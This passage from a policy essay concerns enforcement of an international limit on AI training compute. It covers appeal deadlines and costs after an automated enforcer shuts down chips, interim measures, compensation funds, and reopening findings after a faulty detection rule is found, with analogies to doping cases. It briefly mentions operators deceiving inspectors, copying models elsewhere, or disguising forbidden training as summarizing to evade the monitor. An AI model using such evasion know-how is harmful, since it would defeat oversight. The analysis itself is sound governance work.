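| 5 days | Independent experts report on a rerun of sample jobs | $960,000 | $24 million |
| 8 days | Three panel members hear both sides | $1.5 million | $38 million |
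| 10 days | The panel decides and publishes its reasons | $1.9 million | $48 million |

Each deadline should start when the operator confirms it has received the documents, since a shutdown may also have cut its network connection. Ten days would be enough to rerun computing jobs, but not to take equipment apart, as the operator of the plutonium plant at Tokai had to do. If the panel misses its deadline, the penalty should lapse unless the operator caused the delay.

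The judge's decision at 48 hours matters most. The judge could suspend the penalty, let the chips run under closer inspection, or keep them off and promise compensation if the appeal succeeds. The next table covers the eight days from that decision to the end of the appeal, on the assumption that inspectors on site would need a day to recognize forbidden training.

| | Penalty suspended | Running under inspection | Shutdown with compensation |
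|---|---|---|---|
| Further loss to an innocent operator with 4,000 chips | none | small, but inspectors see more of its work | $1.5 million, repaid later |
| Computing a violator completes with 4,000 chips | 2.8 times the limit | 0.35 times the limit | none |
| Computing a violator completes with 100,000 chips | 69 times the limit | 8.6 times the limit | none |

Suspending the penalty during an appeal lets a guilty operator finish its training run before the panel meets, so every guilty operator would appeal, however weak its case. If inspectors watch the operator more closely instead, it may deceive them or finish before they react. Shutting down the chips stops further training on them, but the operator may already have copied a finished model elsewhere. The operator might also collect compensation if the panel wrongly reversed the finding.

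Running under inspection is clearly the best choice for the archive, because inspectors should catch a violator there well before it reaches the limit. At the larger site they would catch one too late, so the judge should keep most of the chips off. That site could still restart 4,000 chips under inspection, because a violator using that many would progress no faster than one at the archive.

A temporary penalty can run for most of the final penalty's length before a case is decided. In Veerpalu's second case, the ski federation suspended him in September 2019, and two requests to lift the suspension failed. He had been suspended for almost 18 months by the time of the award in March 2021, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *International Ski Federation v. Andrus Veerpalu*. The arbitrator deducted that time from his two-year ban, a credit he could not have received if she had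 acquitted him.

### What money cannot restore

A successful appeal can restart chips and lift sanctions, but by then the archive may have missed a legal deadline, and the data center's other customers may have moved to another provider. Inspectors cannot forget a trade secret they have seen. If a rival government restarted its own AI program because of the false finding, it may refuse to stop again. A missile strike cannot be undone. Penalties that could do irreversible harm should wait until after the appeal, or at least until an independent judge has reviewed the evidence.

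Compensation moves the remaining loss from the innocent operator to whoever pays. Making the accusing government pay would discourage honest accusations as well as careless ones, as with inspection requests. Making the organization that runs the enforcer pay would give it a reason to improve the software, but also a reason to deny its mistakes. A common fund financed by all the parties avoids both problems but gives nobody much reason to be careful. A workable compromise is for the fund to pay quickly and then recover the money from a government that supplied false data or an organization that ignored a known fault.

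Governments could afford these sums. If an enforcer wrongly stopped 20 sites a year, each the size of the archive's, for ten days each, the fund would owe about $38 million a year. A single wrongful ten-day stop at a site with 100,000 chips would cost more than all 20 combined. Victims should not have to sue for years, as Robodebt's victims did. A fixed payment per chip per hour would avoid long disputes about the operator's losses, though it would not cover the losses of the operator's customers.

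Veerpalu's case raises the harder question of whether to compensate someone who may well be guilty but wins because the proof was inadequate. He received 10,000 Swiss francs toward his legal costs. An agreement that paid only operators who prove their innocence would reverse the burden of proof after the accuser had failed to meet it. It would be fairer to pay the fixed amount whenever a finding is overturned and reserve a public declaration of innocence for cases where the evidence supports one. Some violators would then receive money, which is a drawback and another reason to collect good evidence before a shutdown.

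### Correcting the other findings

An error that one operator proves on appeal has probably affected others. Suppose the archive shows that the enforcer's software misclassifies summarizing jobs as training. The same detection rule has produced 60 findings, and operators have appealed only six of them. The organization that runs the enforcer should reopen the other 54 without waiting for appeals, because some operators will have lacked the money or missed the deadline. This requires a record of which software version, threshold and data produced each finding.

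The review should start with findings whose penalties are still in force and those that scored just above the threshold, where a small correction could change the result. Some of the 54 findings will be correct, since an operator may have trained a forbidden model even though the software relied on a faulty rule. Those findings need other evidence, such as network traffic or job records, and should lapse if there is none.

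Correcting a faulty monitor can let real violations go undetected. After the Veerpalu ruling, anti-doping bodies stopped using the growth hormone test until WADA published new limits ten months later, and WADA then asked for retrospective testing, according to Cyclingnews' *WADA asks for retrospective human growth hormone testing*. The new limit for men was 2% higher for the first kit and 14% higher for the second. Forbidden training could be over in days, so an AI agreement could not allow a ten-month gap. The organization should immediately stop the faulty rule from triggering penalties, but keep recording its alarms and send inspectors to the most serious ones. It should test a corrected rule on the archive's job and on staged violations before using it, because a rule that no longer flags summarizing may also miss training disguised as summarizing.
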